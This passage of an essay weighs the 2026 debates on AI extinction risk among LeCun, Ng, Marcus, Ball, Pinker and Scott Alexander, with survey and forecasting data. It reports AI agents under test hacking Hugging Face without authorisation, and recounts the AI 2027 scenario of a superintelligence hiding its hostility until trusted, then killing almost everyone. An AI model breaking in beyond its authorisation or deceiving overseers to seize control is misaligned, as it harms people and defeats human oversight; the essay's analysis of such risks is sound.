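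A shift of three points among people who chose to attend is weak evidence of who is right. Such audiences can hold very different views from researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the typical listener at a similar event at Harvard University arrived believing the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50 percent. The median AI researcher put it at 5 percent in a 2023 survey.

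LeCun gave several more reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as Park Ji-eun reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He said AI improves gradually and in many separate areas, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule humanity. Gradual progress would help, because people could learn from small failures before they faced large ones. But they would need to act on what they learned, and companies racing each other have a strong reason to fix only the visible fault and carry on. Gradual progress can also be too fast for regulators to keep up with.

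LeCun also said that AI development, with proper safety standards, would be safer than building jet aircraft. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had rejected this kind of comparison at the same Senate forum as Ng. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that general AI is different and that the playbook of the last fifty years won't be enough. The history of flying supports Bourgon to some extent. Aircraft became safe because investigators studied one crash after another, and they could do so because each crash killed only a tiny share of humanity. LeCun's comparison holds for AI accidents of that size, but it is much less reassuring about an accident that people couldn't undo.

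LeCun's last reason is that today's systems are not clever enough. He thinks language models mostly reproduce existing human knowledge and don't understand the physical world, so AI needs a new kind of system that can predict what will happen next. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build one, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the limits of language models, though he held this view long before he founded it. In Seoul, he made an exception for mathematics and software development. That is a large exception because AI systems are themselves software, and if machines can improve the programs that train their successors, the present limits may not last. The new kind of system he wants to build would presumably remove some of those limits too.

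*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's p(doom), his stated probability of an AI disaster such as human extinction, as below 0.01 percent, compared with 20 percent for Bengio and 10 to 20 percent for Hinton. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, yet LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times lower than the other two. Anyone who appeals to expert opinion on this question therefore has to explain why they trust one expert over another. LeCun denies that AI will cause extinction, but he doesn't base his case on a claim that nuclear war or climate change is more dangerous.

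### The warnings of autumn 2026

The argument intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

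Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies must "pace the frontier" by coordinating to slow AI progress.

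Nine days after the resignation, Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the boom to win publicity and influence regulation, and was doing it again. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, found that the wave of posts that followed Coxon's came from imitation rather than coordination. She also noted that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control alongside the more familiar risks that Ng wants to put first.

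Part of the alarm came from an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed poor oversight and badly designed test environments, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked.

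Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the Munk Debate, also thinks OpenAI's security was inadequate, and she and LeCun are probably right. But that explanation is less reassuring than LeCun suggests. If the agents did what people asked, then skilled engineers gave capable machines a task and got a break-in nobody wanted, much as Russell had predicted. If the agents disobeyed, as other accounts suggest, the problem is worse. LeCun himself says many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, so it is odd to rely on them to prevent the next incident.

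Mitchell points out that the operators could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. This is good evidence that the model was nowhere near able to take over the world. But the operators' inattention weakens the second step in Ng's calculation, which assumes that somebody or something would notice a rogue system and stop it. The companies may well build better monitoring after this embarrassment, but until they do, Ng's figure of 1 percent looks optimistic.

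### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Ng told the Senate that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them. A start-up can't easily afford licences and long reports, and developers of free, open-source software may not be able to afford them at all. He said non-profits can raise money to fight the dangers they describe, and individuals can earn speaking fees. He accepted that some people who promote these fears are sincere.

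The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the executives were worried before they had companies to promote, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence about timing is strong. Amodei took part in a debate on how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations would cooperate on safety. The 2026 call to pace development fits what he had been saying for years. Coxon's case also counts against a corporate plot, since he probably gave up millions of dollars in Anthropic shares.

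LeCun unintentionally supports Alexander's third argument. He calls Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says, and he describes talk of extinction as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He and Ng agree that the warnings are wrong, but if LeCun is right that they are bad marketing, Ng has misjudged why companies issue them.

For opinion outside the companies, Alexander relies on a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says all participants in the 2024 survey had published at a leading AI venue. Alexander reports that over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that 72 percent wanted safety research given more priority, and that most respondents were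 academics with no company affiliation.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one version, a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent, far above the median. Many of the worried were also hopeful, since about two-thirds of all respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

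Critics have attacked these surveys for years. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the organisers frame the question. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the organisers asked about extinction in four different ways and got similar answers. The wording still matters when comparing the results with LeCun's and Ng's views, because it combines extinction with permanent loss of power. A researcher who expects people to survive under machine rule would count as worried, yet could agree with Ng that AI won't kill everybody.

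In 2023 Ng also objected, like Pinker, that vivid disasters distort people's estimates, and he added that averaging those estimates doesn't remove the error. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, which gives Ng some support but weakens the experts' dismissals as much as their warnings.

The surveys are much better evidence about motives than about the probability of extinction. Academics with no stake in Anthropic gain nothing when it shuts out competitors, and many of them are worried anyway. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Still, a sincere executive can lobby for rules that happen to hurt smaller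 rivals, so Ng's warning about licensing deserves an answer even if he is wrong about the companies' motives.

### Marcus and Ball

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dislikes both the companies and the people warning about them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon accurately described what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. He complains that "Doomers" have spent a decade making those companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time somebody announces that AI will kill us all. Alexander's evidence of sincerity doesn't count against this claim, which is about the effect of the warnings. The claim is hard to test, though, because investors had many other reasons to buy into AI during those years.

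Marcus also asks how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He has never seen a convincing answer, and he thinks the people who imagine such a war know very little about war. Killing everyone would be very difficult, as it would be with nuclear weapons, but that doesn't rule out a global catastrophe or a world in which people survive and never regain control. Marcus denies that AI will cause extinction by 2030, though he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. He sees many real risks in AI and doesn't rank them below nuclear war or climate change.

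The British science writer Philip Ball is more interested in who gets to define the danger. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but thinks Hubinger had no basis for his 10 percent figure. He worries that such claims draw attention away from present harms such as fraud and deepfakes, although Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this effect on readers in their experiments. He also objects to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", because they shift the blame from the company to its software.

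Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. If so, the academics in Grace's survey may be less independent of the industry than Alexander assumes. But outsiders must have influenced the industry too, because Amodei was worried about superintelligence before he joined it. Ball ranks extinction by AI below the harm AI already does, whereas Pinker ranks it below nuclear war and climate change.

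## The exchange between Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

Scott Alexander, who disputed the idea of a corporate plot, is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In its "race" ending, a superintelligence named Consensus-1 cures most diseases, ends poverty and waits until people think they have solved the problem of controlling it. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

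Pinker quotes this passage at the start of his long essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November 2026. He remarks that 2027, the year the authors had thought most likely, was only about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because in the scenario AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, and the killing he quotes comes three years later. He does mention that the authors' median dates were later.

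### A duel declined

The quarrel began on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, Alexander wrote that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the online magazine Quillette. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He had taken part in only one, which his side won, and he hadn't found it edifying.

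Pinker apologised for any offence and said he had criticised ideas, never Alexander himself. But he stood by the word "preposterous" for most of what he calls "doomer scenarios", beginning with the paperclip maximiser.

Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and joked that he had proposed one only because California doesn't allow duels. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". On Twitter, he had accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people who fear AI do so because they are male, or that they shouldn't be trusted because their lives are unconventional. Pinker's distinction between ideas and people is sound, but he hasn't always kept to it. When he blames fear of AI on projected "alpha-male psychology", he explains why people hold that fear, which doesn't show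 that they are wrong.

### Is intelligence a quantity?

The main disagreement is about what intelligence is. In his letter, Pinker says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He replies with his view from *Enlightenment Now* that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

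Pinker had defended this view in the summer of 2022, when he debated Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had reviewed *Enlightenment Now*, about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger and trained them on more text. The debate grew out of emails with Alexander, Gary Marcus and others. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, and he and Alexander by its abilities.

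Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate scaling* (2022). He made an exception for *g*, the statistical measure behind IQ tests, which reflects how people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But he said *g* is no more a mechanism than horsepower is. He also compared superintelligence to a comic-book superpower, arguing that being able to imagine a man who flies and sees through walls doesn't mean any kind of body could do it. Asked whether superintelligence is a coherent idea, Aaronson gave a qualified yes, though he couldn't define it exactly or say whether or when AI would reach it.

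The comparison with horsepower helps Pinker less than he thinks. Horsepower helps predict which car will win a race, even though it doesn't explain how an engine works. Alexander's 2026 reply relies only on this kind of prediction. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will do so "just before the AI reaches human level".

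Alexander also argues that mental abilities rise together. Psychologists have found something like *g* in rats and other animals as well as in people. Alexander writes that among AI systems of different generations, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills. The blogger Richard Hanania had suggested to Pinker in 2023 that arguments about *g* mislead people here. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania says these arguments may have primed people to imagine a single scale that ranks every species and machine.

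Many abilities may improve together in AI systems simply because each generation gets more computing power and data, just as rich countries tend to have both better roads and better hospitals. That wouldn't prove that the systems have a single general ability, but an ability nobody wanted, such as skill at deceiving people, might still appear along with the useful ones.

Pinker's argument about experiments is stronger. If knowledge of the world is the bottleneck, AI should advance fastest where it can check its own work without waiting for anything to happen, above all in mathematics and programming. LeCun treats these two fields as exceptions, and AI has achieved extraordinary results in them. Alexander mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow.

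Forecasting is harder to fit into Pinker's account. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. The systems can't run experiments on an election. They work from information that people can also read, so some of their advantage must come from reasoning better about what is already known.

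Alexander's argument also doesn't require a machine that knows everything. The machine only has to be better than people at achieving its goals, and it can achieve them slowly. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has years to learn while people give it more and more control of the economy. Pinker's argument is strong against a machine that works out how to conquer the world in an afternoon, but much weaker against one that has its own laboratories.

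### Pinker's predictions about AI

Alexander accuses Pinker of thinking, at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019, that AI was unlikely to become much more intelligent. Pinker's record is only slightly better than Alexander claims.

In 2022, Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at very simple sums. They couldn't reliably give the total when told that somebody had put two trophies on a table and then added another. Alexander predicted that later versions would stop making such mistakes. Pinker replied that perhaps they would, but he doubted it. GPT-4 came out nine months later and could do the sum.

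In the same essay, *Will future deep learning models with more parameters…* (2022), Pinker admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do, but he warned against mistaking this for "a path toward omniscience and omnipotence". He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one, though people now use language models for all three every day.

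Pinker's explanation for GPT-3's limits matters more than his missed prediction. He thought that people use language mainly to express and perceive intentions, and that GPT-3 couldn't represent intentions because its designers had given up thinking about the problem. Later models learned to follow requests without anyone first working out a theory of intentions. Pinker can fairly say that size alone didn't produce this ability, since companies also trained the models on people's judgements of their answers. But this training was still learning from examples, the approach whose limits he had stressed.

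In a 2023 interview with the *Harvard Gazette*, Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening must have been alive in the afternoon. "I doubt it will improve exponentially," he said. Alexander treats this as a third denial that AI would get better, which is unfair because something can improve steadily without improving exponentially. But the improvement was exponential on at least one important measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks these systems could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

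Pinker has repeatedly underestimated AI, so his confidence that intelligence will run into limits before it becomes dangerous deserves less weight than it did in 2018, though none of this shows that AI will kill anybody.

### People still make the chips

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) sums up the later stages of the dispute in a parody in which the novelist Ayn Rand awards points to both men. Pinker and Alexander disagreed, as Pinker and Russell had, about whether a machine could acquire goals its builders never intended. Pinker also regards AI's dependence on people to build its chips and generate its electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, but Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves.

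Pinker is right that an AI that killed everyone today would soon shut down, because nobody would be left to repair the power stations. But AI will no longer depend on people once robots can do the repairs, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build such robots. In *AI 2027*, the AIs already have their own factories and solar panels when they attack people.

The argument that an AI would need human workers also applies to some disasters better than others. Such an AI has a reason not to kill all of its workers, but it could kill a tenth of humanity and still have plenty left. The argument doesn't apply to a machine that doesn't plan ahead, or to terrorists who use AI to design a disease.

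### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. The lower figure comes from *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post in which Alexander set out his beliefs for people who had misunderstood them. Robbins quotes Pinker as calling such estimates "moods with decimal points". Pinker had made much the same objection in *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that a probability for such an event only reflects how confident the person giving it feels.

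The objection has some force because nobody can check such a number in the usual way. If a forecaster gives one candidate in each of a hundred elections a 20 percent chance of winning, we can count how many of those candidates win. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast. A bet wouldn't help either, since the person who bet on extinction could never collect.

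Pinker has also criticised the reasoning behind the numbers. In a 2023 passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people worried about AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic supports him for detailed stories. Even if each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is only about 11 percent. So *AI 2027* is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. But AI could cause a disaster in many other ways, and the total risk is the chance that any of them happens.

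Pinker has to judge probabilities even if he refuses to put numbers on them. When he calls a scenario preposterous, he is saying that its probability is very low, and he can't rank nuclear war above AI without comparing how likely they are. Numbers at least let people see how far apart their views are. Whether Alexander's true estimate is 20 or 33 percent hardly matters if Pinker's is a tiny fraction of 1 percent.

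### Nuclear war and AI in numbers

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about one in ten for AI and about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. He counted extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential, including a lasting dictatorship, as existential catastrophes. Ord presented the figures as rough, but even if each were wrong by a factor of three, the risk from AI would still be far higher than the other two.

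One person's judgement may be idiosyncratic, so the forecasts of larger groups are useful. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risk of various disasters by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and the rest were experts of various kinds. Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. These were the median estimates:

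| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war causes extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Their median estimates roughly suggest, when divided, that 18 percent of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2 percent of nuclear ones. A nuclear war would eventually stop and probably leave some survivors, whereas a hostile AI could keep looking for them.

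The experts put AI first on both counts. However, AI experts judged AI and nuclear experts judged nuclear war, so the two groups may have had different standards, or each may have overrated the danger it studied. The superforecasters judged both risks, so their comparison is more direct. The tournament didn't produce comparable figures for climate change, so it can't test that part of Pinker's ranking.

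These forecasts are out of date. The participants finished before ChatGPT came out, and the superforecasters expected AI progress to be much slower than it has been. Their median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. If the superforecasters doubled their estimate for an AI catastrophe in response, that would be enough to put AI above nuclear war on that measure too. They might also raise their nuclear estimate, now that New START has expired.

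A later project by the same institute suggests that more discussion wouldn't bring Pinker and Alexander much closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics were brought together for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, which left the worried group's estimate more than 160 times higher.

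AI forecasters might eventually provide a new opinion on the risk of extinction. But Alexander says researchers still need to learn how far these systems' success carries over to less conventional questions, such as what would follow if some event happened. Whether humanity will go extinct is a very unconventional question, so a good record of forecasting elections would be only weak evidence that a system had answered it correctly.

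### What Pinker now accepts

Pinker no longer treats AI as a largely imaginary danger. Quillette printed his September letter under the line "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive". According to Robbins, both he and Alexander think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it outright. Pinker proposes safeguards that include making companies legally liable for the harm they cause. Alexander wants limits on computing power, and would accept a permanent ban on machines smarter than people if research into controlling them fails.

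Pinker can support such safeguards without accepting Alexander's odds, and he still dismissed most stories of AI doom in his September letter. Legal liability suits ordinary accidents, because a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to prevent them. Because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, liability is a much weaker safeguard against it.
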